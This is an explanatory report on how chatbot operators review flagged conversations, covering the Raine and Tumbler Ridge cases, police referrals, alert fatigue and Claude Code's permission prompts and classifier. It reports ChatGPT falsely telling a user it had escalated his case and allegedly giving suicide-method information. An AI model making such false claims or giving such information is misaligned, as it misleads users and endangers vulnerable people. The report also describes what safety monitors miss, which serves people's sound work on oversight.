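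Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. If a user is likely to act within ten minutes, the three-minute average in Facebook's simulation would often be fast enough, but the 22-minute average after the small increase in workload would usually be too slow. Reviewers also have to work at night, and keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five employees, which a small operator may not be able to afford. For harms that develop this fast, such an operator should withhold the answer or have the chatbot respond differently, and use flags for problems that can wait until morning.

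## What happened to flagged chatbot conversations

A mass shooting in Canada and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide have made public some of what happens after a chatbot company's software detects a dangerous conversation. Most of the information comes from the company or from families suing it, all of whom have a stake in the outcome.

For a flag to prevent harm, the software has to detect the problem, a person has to review it in time and judge it correctly, and the company has to take an action that works. In the invented service from earlier sections, ten reviewers open the day's flags at random. The software detects 95% of harmful outputs, reviewers open 38% of the flags and recognise 90% of the harmful outputs they open, and a timely review prevents half the harm. Multiplied together, these rates mean that flagging prevents about 16% of the harm. Raising detection to 99% would increase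 that to only 17%, while opening 90% of the flags in time would increase it to 38%. To learn from a real case, an operator therefore needs to know which step failed.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their original *Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that the system never stopped a conversation.

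If these figures are right, the failure seems to have come at the review step rather than from a badly chosen threshold. Even a 90% threshold would have left 23 messages, which one reviewer could have read in an afternoon, but nobody had the job of looking for such messages. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes an OpenAI team that looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

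The family alleges that detection also failed, and that Adam's last photograph, which showed a noose, scored 0% for self-harm. ChatGPT's reply showed that the model understood what the noose was for, but the model could use the rest of the conversation, which a check of a single image cannot do. The family contrasts this score with OpenAI documentation that puts the classifier's accuracy on self-harm at up to 99.8%. That figure means little when harm is rare, since a classifier that never detected anything would be 99.9% accurate in the invented service.

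The family also alleges that the system produced its scores in real time. That needs proof, because outside developers can run old messages through a moderation classifier that OpenAI offers. Scores produced after Adam's death would show what the software could detect, but not what OpenAI had on record while he was alive.

In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

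The two sides' figures can both be accurate. A hundred referrals would show that the chatbot often responded as intended, but not that any person at OpenAI knew about Adam. The referral count also leaves out what ChatGPT wrote between referrals. On the day the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe an answer was and failed to block it.

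A court may have to decide whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Operators can still learn from the case, because a person who had read the flags might have been able to help him, whatever caused his distress.

The family also objects to how OpenAI handled such conversations. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer questions about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI could block text when it wanted to. The comparison is a little unfair, because a request for a named book is much easier to recognise than a conversation that gradually moves towards suicide. Ni and Yang's concern about sudden refusals, discussed earlier, is a good reason to keep talking to someone in distress. But it doesn't justify giving that person information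 about methods, which the family alleges ChatGPT did.

Liability remains an open question. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on December 1, 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

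### A review that never existed

Allan Brooks, another ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in 2025 in a conversation that convinced him the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. Like the Raine scores, this shows that software could detect the problem, but not that anyone at OpenAI received an alert.

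When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. Adler describes these as false promises. A user who believes them may not contact the company another way, so a chatbot that can't send a conversation to a reviewer should direct the user to someone who can.

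### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. People reviewed the flag, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. The company judged that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.

Detection and review both worked, about eight months before the attack. The failure, if it was one, lay in what OpenAI did next.

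In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI described its threshold as an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A user who describes what they will do tonight would fit that test, but it is likely to exclude someone whose plan is vague or months away, even if they are serious. Dropping the imminence requirement would cover more people like the attacker, but also many who write violent things and never hurt anyone.

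Knowing how the case ended makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users had written similar things at the time and then harmed nobody. It is also uncertain whether the police could have prevented the attack. They might have found nothing they could act on, or they might have prevented it by speaking to the family.

OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker had a second account, which exposed an obvious weakness in the ban. Banning users stops them from getting help through one account, but it doesn't protect the people they may be planning to hurt. When a user seems dangerous to others, a ban alone may also leave everyone knowing less, because the company can no longer see what that person would have written next.

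OpenAI has since said that it would refer the case to the police under its revised criteria. In effect, it has accepted that the old threshold was too high for such a case, though not that a referral would have saved lives.

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI's defence concerns the detection step. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the conversations contained no sign of a plan, more reviewers would not have helped. OpenAI can't make the same argument so easily about Tumbler Ridge, because its own staff had discussed the account.

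### How OpenAI describes its review process

OpenAI described its current process in April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The table compares the August 2025 description with OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people review | Conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others | Flagged accounts and conversations |
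| Who reviews them | A "small team" trained on OpenAI's usage policies | Trained staff, with a deeper investigation for the most serious cases |
| When OpenAI contacts the police | It may do so for an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | It does so for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user names no target, means or time |
| What happens in self-harm cases | No referral to the police, for privacy | Parents with linked accounts may get a notice in rare cases |
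| What a ban covers | The account | The account, the user's other accounts and attempts to open new ones |

The April criteria still include the word "imminent". OpenAI calls the criteria flexible, but it would have to interpret them very loosely to cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the attack was eight months away. An outsider couldn't predict the company's decision from the published wording alone.

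The self-harm row is also relevant to the Raine case. Under the policy described in August 2025, even a reviewer who read Adam's messages promptly would not have called the police, and OpenAI introduced its parental controls only that autumn, after his death. The reviewer could perhaps have stopped the conversations or changed how ChatGPT responded. Reviewers can do little about what they read unless they have useful actions available for each category of harm.

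OpenAI says that when an account or conversation is flagged, trained staff review the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* instead describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

Both descriptions could be true. OpenAI's statement includes no deadline, so a flag that a reviewer opens after three weeks still counts as assessed. OpenAI may also queue only a small part of what its classifiers detect and count only that part as flagged. The two descriptions may also refer to different periods, and the team may have grown between them. The size of the team matters less than how quickly it opens urgent cases, and OpenAI's statement doesn't include that figure. At the earlier assumed rate of 420 cases per reviewer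 per day, ten people would need about eight months to read a million messages.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give an earlier total for comparison or the number of users or conversations. OpenAI also didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people or how many led to an arrest.

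Without those figures, 200 referrals could come from a good system or a very bad one. The rows below are invented, and each assumes 200 referrals about 200 different users.

| Users who really were planning violence | Justified referrals | Share of referrals that were justified | Share of dangerous users referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190 | 95% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 190 | 95% | 5% |
| 250 | 20 | 10% | 8% |

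In the second row, OpenAI would be careful but would miss nearly everyone who was planning violence. In the third, it would send the police to 180 people who had planned none. A rise in the next quarter's total would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from more violent users, better detection, a lower threshold or growth in ChatGPT's use.

OpenAI can follow up with the police to estimate what share of its referrals were justified, though a visit that turns up nothing doesn't prove that the person was harmless. The share of dangerous users it misses is much harder to measure. A random sample of unflagged conversations would probably contain no planned attacks. Working backwards from known attacks, as in Tumbler Ridge, finds some of the users it missed, but not those who planned an attack and gave up.

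OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first, covering July to December 2026, due in early 2027. According to Rijo, the reports will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. The most useful additions would be the number of flags, the share that staff reviewed and the time each review took. Readers could then tell whether OpenAI's or the Pulitzer Center's description of the process is closer to current practice.

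Courts may force companies to disclose some of these numbers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. If any of these cases reaches discovery, when the parties must exchange evidence, OpenAI may have to produce internal records. But lawyers would choose those records for what they prove about particular users, and the worst cases can't show how the review queue usually performs.

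### Alerts to parents

Besides contacting the police, OpenAI may notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's if its software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI sends the notice by email, text message, push notification or all three. Parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to help keep the teenager safe.

Parental alerts can work as designed and still reach few of the teenagers they are meant for, because they depend on more steps than an ordinary flag. The family has to have linked the accounts, and the parent has to see the notice and respond well. To illustrate with invented figures, if software detects 80% of the serious cases, reviewers confirm 80% of those in time and 80% of parents see the notice in time, alerts help about half of the teenagers with linked accounts who need it. If only a quarter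 of families have linked their accounts, that falls to about 13% of all the teenagers who need help.

Human review has a drawback here too. It makes each alert to parents more believable but delays it. Automatic alerts would be faster, but acute distress is rare, so most of them might be false, and parents who had received two or three false alerts could easily ignore the next. OpenAI gives no typical delay for review, so parents can't tell whether an alert would arrive within minutes or the next day.

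In an independent test, the child safety group Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That test judged the whole service. To measure the alerts, a tester would use linked accounts to hold some conversations that should trigger an alert and others that only look alarming, then record how many alerts arrived and how soon. A small test can reveal a serious fault, but it can't measure the alert rate precisely. If 20 conversations that should trigger an alert produced none, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 14%.

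Most parents would want to know that their child was thinking about suicide, and most would try to help. But some teenagers are in distress because of what happens at home, and alerting a parent could put them in more danger. The reviewer therefore has to read more of the teenager's private conversation to judge whether the parent is safe to tell.

### Objections to review and referral

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of doing too little, but a case in Brazil has led to the opposite complaint. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer who allegedly told ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13, 2026, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt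 and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The missing replies could greatly change how the man's messages read. "I'll do it on Friday" could refer to writing if ChatGPT had just asked about the next chapter of a thriller, or to a real plan if it had just urged the user to call someone. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation, so they may have had more context than the investigators. The replies might have made the man look less dangerous or more dangerous. Either way, an operator that refers someone to the police should send both sides of the relevant exchange.

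The arrest is weak evidence for or against OpenAI's policy. The man may have been about to kill his son, in which case 54 days in custody did far less harm than the killing would have, or he may have planned nothing. OpenAI linked to a report of the case to support its statement that referrals were working. If the authorities held him continuously until August 13, however, they arrested him around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

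Review also intrudes on people whom OpenAI never refers to anyone. In the Pulitzer Center article, a woman named Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Besides safety reviewers, contractors read real prompts to improve OpenAI's models, according to Cox. Users can't easily find out which of these people, if any, have read their conversations. OpenAI says it has limits on access and confidentiality rules, which reduce the risk of a leak but still let strangers read users' conversations.

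The most serious objection is that people will stop confiding if they expect to be reported. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. OpenAI's system held information that nobody close to her had, which is a strong reason for a person to review such conversations. But she might not have written it if she had expected someone to read it.

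Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that the chatbot's own response helps 10% of the people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and that human review would help another 5%. If a share *q* of these people stop disclosing because they know about the review, the policy helps more people only if

(1 − *q*) × 15% > 10%

which means that *q* must be below one third. If review helped only another 1%, it would do more harm than good once about 9% stopped disclosing. Some of those who stopped would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which would raise the limit, and others would tell nobody. The figures are invented, and one woman's story can't supply the real ones. An operator could learn something by comparing how often users disclose such thoughts before and after it announces a reporting policy, though other changes over the same period could affect the result.

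The objection is weaker for threats to other people, because the possible victim has not agreed to the risk and may have no other protection. It is stronger for self-harm, especially if the report would send police to someone in crisis. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2025, when it referred some threats against others to police but no self-harm cases.

A less intrusive option is to let users decide in advance whom the company may tell. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who is notified if the user may need support. This addresses much of the privacy objection, since the user has agreed to it and chosen someone safe. It can't help people who name nobody, who may include those who have hidden suicidal thoughts from everyone they know.

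## Alert fatigue in reviewers and users

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention to alerts as they see many that need no action. A reviewer working through a queue may open a flag in time but still miss the harm because they have stopped reading carefully. Alert fatigue also affects users who see the same warning or permission request all day. Hospitals, security teams and browser makers have studied it for longer than AI companies have.

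### Three causes

| Cause | Example | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | A reviewer gets 900 flags and has time for 420 | Fewer flags or more reviewers | A more striking alert |
| Learned distrust | Nine of the last ten flags were harmless | Higher precision | More reviewers, because each still sees the same mix |
| Habituation | A user sees an identical box for the sixtieth time | Showing it less often or changing how it looks | Higher precision, if the box stays as frequent and looks the same |

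Habituation means that people respond less to an alert as they see it repeatedly, and it can happen even when every alert is correct. Distrust is more like a reasonable conclusion that people draw from their experience with the alerts.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of overload and habituation, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. Repeats rarely tell a clinician anything new, so the lower acceptance with more repeats fits clinicians learning to distrust reminders.

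Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't fall over time, although six is a small sample. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may therefore depend on the alert.

Responses seem to depend on how many alerts people have seen in the past as well as how many are on the screen. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* followed 418 physicians who received an alert about patients with signs of depression. The quarter who had seen the most alerts of all kinds in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding than the quarter who had seen the fewest. The study did not randomly assign physicians to these groups, and either distrust or habituation could explain the result.

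### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, unsafe doses and harmful drug interactions, but they dismiss, or override, most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and reported a rate of 79.8%.

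Many alerts should be overridden, so an override doesn't prove fatigue. For example, a doctor may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for years. In Poly and colleagues' review, evaluators judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The table shows one of those studies, on outpatient prescribing.

| Alert about | Clinicians overrode | Evaluators judged the override appropriate |
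|---|---|---|
| An allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| An interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| A duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An operator who saw only the override rates would treat both kinds of alert the same way, even though the allergy rules need to be cut back and the kidney alerts need more attention.

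Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that fatigue would better explain overrides if people overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. If rates differ widely between types, clinicians may instead be misjudging a particular danger, and stating that danger more clearly could help more than cutting alerts. Only one of the 22 reviews they examined defined a way to measure alert fatigue. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

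Many overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 cases involving 20 frequently overridden alerts and found that only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically relevant. That is close to the 8.7% precision of the hypothetical moderation service.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. The median clinician saw only 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so the time needed to read them can't explain most of the haste. Doctors took a median of ten seconds to answer a new alert about high blood pressure in its first two months, and six seconds from the third month on. They may have stopped thinking about it, or learned where the right option was.

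Asking people whether they feel tired won't reliably show whether they still pay attention to alerts. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they no longer relied on them. A review team could likewise feel little fatigue while missing nearly all the problems in the outputs it reviews.

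### Security teams

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a nine-person team of this kind at a US supercomputing centre. Its network monitoring produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% related to successful attacks. If all nine members had worked every day and shared the alerts equally, each would have faced roughly 2,700 to 15,000 a day, although software handled some automatically.

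Few of these alerts were detection errors. At least 27% were for failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. A crime novelist's murder scene is a benign trigger for a violence classifier, and a more accurate classifier would still detect it.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found in *99% False Positives* that practitioners attributed most supposed false positives to benign triggers. Of 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title reflects practitioners' perception rather than a measured rate. Analysts cope by starting with the tools they trust, filtering out noise and reconfiguring the others. Some are under pressure to close cases quickly, which gives them an incentive to dismiss alerts.

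In the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, a detection tool found the malware and one security team escalated the alarm, but a second team took no action. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say such settings are common because teams that see many false alarms don't trust software to act alone. Distrust can therefore lead teams to disable automatic protection as well as ignore alerts.

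A reviewer can have high overall accuracy without paying attention. In the invented service, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 91% of the time. Operators should measure how many harmful cases each reviewer recognises separately from how many harmless ones they dismiss.

### Browser warnings

Browser warnings show that people can heed alerts. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in real use. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's. Connection warnings often appear on harmless sites with a faulty certificate, which gives users a reason to distrust the warnings.

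The gap between the browsers suggested that design mattered, though their users may also have differed. Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's connection warning, and nearly 30% more users chose the safe option (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They credit the improvement to making the safe choice more prominent, and say they failed in their other goal of making the warning easy to understand.

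An operator should copy this design only for alerts that are usually right. If more than nine in ten answers with warnings are harmless, as in the earlier worked example, steering people away from them will mostly deprive users of good answers.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many users have also reduced the number of prompts themselves, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

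A careful user would also approve most commands, because most are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan is more open to changes than a single command.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers didn't refuse the command even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or cared less because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

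Anthropic responded by replacing most approval prompts with a classifier. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and Team plans have used this "auto mode" by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. If the classifier blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

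The classifier blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands. The human testers had caught six of the 116 it allowed, so asking people to approve everything the classifier passed would have added very little protection in this test. Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, where a person can give a single decision more attention.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

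### Tested remedies

The most direct remedy is to send fewer alerts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes sandboxing, which lets an agent work freely inside set boundaries and requires permission only outside them. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Tiering alerts by severity reserves interruptions for the most serious ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same underlying rules. One sorted alerts by severity, and the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital didn't let clinicians override those, so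 its 100% reflects the block rather than clinicians' attention. More recent evidence is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that tiers and required justifications have worked in single-site studies.

Changing an alert's appearance can slow habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports a three-week experiment with permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when their appearance kept changing. Changing the appearance does not reduce false alarms or the distrust they cause.

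Requiring a response makes people spend longer on an alert. In the Duke study, clinicians spent a median of 2.2 to 2.3 seconds on inpatient alerts they could close with one click and 7.1 seconds on those that required a reply. They spent some of the extra time typing or choosing an option rather than thinking about the alert.

People often ask for alerts to show their reasons, but there is less evidence that this helps. Alahmadi and colleagues included explainable alarms in the requirements they drew from their interviews, but they didn't test how much difference explanations make. Explanations also call for care because, in the experiment described earlier, shaded words made people agree with an AI more often without making them check more. A reviewer probably benefits more from seeing the passage that triggered the flag and the messages around it than from a fluent argument that the flag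 is correct.

Known test cases, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, measure attention directly. They may also reduce distrust a little, because reviewers see more cases that need action. Anthropic used them only to measure attention, so its study does not estimate any such benefit.

### What a quieter system can miss

Cutting false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Auto mode's classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one stops. According to Anthropic, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

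Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 809 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions and miss about one more dangerous action. The trade is then worthwhile unless a missed danger is nearly 800 times as bad as a needless block, which it might well be for a command that could delete a company's records.

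Alerts that rarely help can still be worth keeping. Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 harmful drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. That is about one harmful effect prevented for every 700 prescriptions. If clinicians spent three seconds on each prescription's alerts, they spent about 35 minutes for each harmful effect prevented. That is a good use of their time, provided that the unhelpful alerts don't make them careless about later ones. Before removing such alerts, an operator should find out which types produced the benefit.

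Silenced alerts also tend to stay silenced. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Maintainers added 5.4 exceptions, which silence a rule in particular circumstances, for every one they withdrew. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exceptions remain in force after three years. Few people seem to go back and check them, though these figures don't show that the exceptions hid real attacks. A moderation team can give every exception an expiry date, keep logging the silenced detections and review a sample of them.

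### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget sets the maximum number of alerts each person receives in a day and the minimum share of those alerts that must be correct. Cases that don't fit within these limits need a different action, such as blocking or logging.

To set the daily limit, an operator should first measure how long reviewers take when they are paying attention, for example by having them write a reason for each decision during a trial week. If a case takes one minute, as assumed earlier, leaving a fifth of the day free for surges and difficult cases cuts each reviewer's limit from 420 cases to 336. Ten reviewers could then review 3,360 of the invented service's 10,940 daily detections, and the operator would have to handle the other 7,580 another way. Users have their own work to do, so their limit should be far lower. No study here gives a safe number, but Anthropic's results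 suggest that 50 prompts in a session is too many. A handful a day is a sensible place to start testing.

The minimum precision depends on what the extra alerts do to the rest of the queue. Take the ten reviewers from the earlier ranking example, who open 855 harmful outputs a day and recognise 90% of them. The operator wants to add 500 flags from a new category, of which 1% are harmful. Even if the reviewers have time for them, the added noise might lower their recognition rate to 89%. They would then miss about 8.6 more of the original harmful outputs and catch about 4.5 of the five new ones, so the extra flags would do more harm than good. The break-even point is

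minimum precision = (harmful flags already in the queue × fall in recognition) / (new flags × recognition afterwards)

which here is (855 × 0.01) / (500 × 0.89), or about 1.9%. The calculation treats all harms as equally serious, so a category of much graver harm can justify a lower precision.

The operator needs a baseline. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests tracking the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the growth of the queue. Each organisation has to set its own limits. The operator should also record decision times and approval rates for each person and each type of alert.

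The clearest sign in these records that people have stopped paying attention is a falling decision time combined with an approval rate close to 100%. For people reviewing flags, it is a falling decision time combined with a dismissal rate close to 100%. Either change alone can be harmless, since experienced people work faster and a good run of outputs needs few interventions. When both occur, the operator should use test cases to check whether people are still paying attention.

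Testing each reviewer with 20 known harmful cases a month, or about one each working day, is enough to detect a large decline in the share they recognise. A reviewer who still recognises 90% of harmful cases would catch 15 or fewer of the 20 only about 4% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time for a reviewer whose recognition had fallen to 60%. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, and a test result must never lead to action against a real user.

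The pattern of misses can suggest the cause. If misses cluster at the end of a shift or on busy days, reviewers are probably getting too many cases a day. If they occur mainly in the categories with the most false alarms, reviewers may distrust those flags, and the operator should raise the precision of those categories or take them out of the queue. If reviewers miss cases even in categories where the flags are usually right, and do better when the screen looks different, habituation is the likely cause.

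## Writing and testing a policy for one deployment

To write a policy, an operator has to apply the costs, review rates and alert budgets from the earlier sections to a particular service. Suppose a US health insurer runs a chat assistant for its members. The assistant can read their plan and claims records, answers general questions about medicines, and accepts photos of bills and prescriptions. Like the invented service, it produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and has ten reviewers, and it uses the same classifier. Of the 10,940 daily detections, 4,000 concern personal data, 3,490 coverage, 3,000 drug doses, 440 suicide or self-harm, and 10 the sexual exploitation of children.

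The insurer starts with the categories that the law governs. For the others, it asks how bad the harm would be, whether removing a few words would prevent it, who would suffer it, and whether a person could step in before it happens. It sets thresholds last, because the answers sometimes make a threshold unnecessary.

### What the law already decides

| Rule | Does it cover this assistant? | What the policy does |
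|---|---|---|
| US duty to report child sexual exploitation | Possibly | Acts as if it does |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Probably not, if the assistant stays close to customer service | Refers suicidal users to a crisis line anyway |
| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | The same answer as for SB 243 | Takes legal advice before July |
| New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025 | Probably not | Gives the same crisis referral |
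| New York's Article 48, from January 2027 | Probably yes | Treats New York users as minors until it has established that they are adults |
| EU duty to explain a restriction | No | Gives a reason anyway |

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting centre, "as soon as reasonably possible". Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement, which a text conversation can reveal. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, providers don't have to scan for such material, but must preserve what they report for a year. A provider of this size can be fined up to $600,000 for a first knowing failure to report.

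It is less clear whether an insurer is a "provider". An older federal regulation, eCFR's *Submission of reports to the "Cyber Tipline"*, refers to communication and computing services offered "to the public", but this assistant serves only members. The policy assumes that the duty applies, because failing to file a required report would be much worse than filing one that wasn't required. A trained person still has to confirm each case, since a parent may upload a photo of a baby's rash with a claim.

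The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, excludes a bot "used only for customer service". The insurer's assistant may not qualify for this exclusion, because it also discusses medicines with frightened people. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a chatbot can fall under the law even if nobody designed it as a companion, provided that it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs. The insurer therefore turns off memory between sessions. It also counts its crisis referrals, because operators under SB 243 must report that number every year from July 2027.

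SB 1119 keeps the same definition and adds duties towards children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a child seems at risk of suicide. According to Eichen and Leong, when a threat is credible and imminent, operators can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The insurer gives everyone the crisis line in any case.

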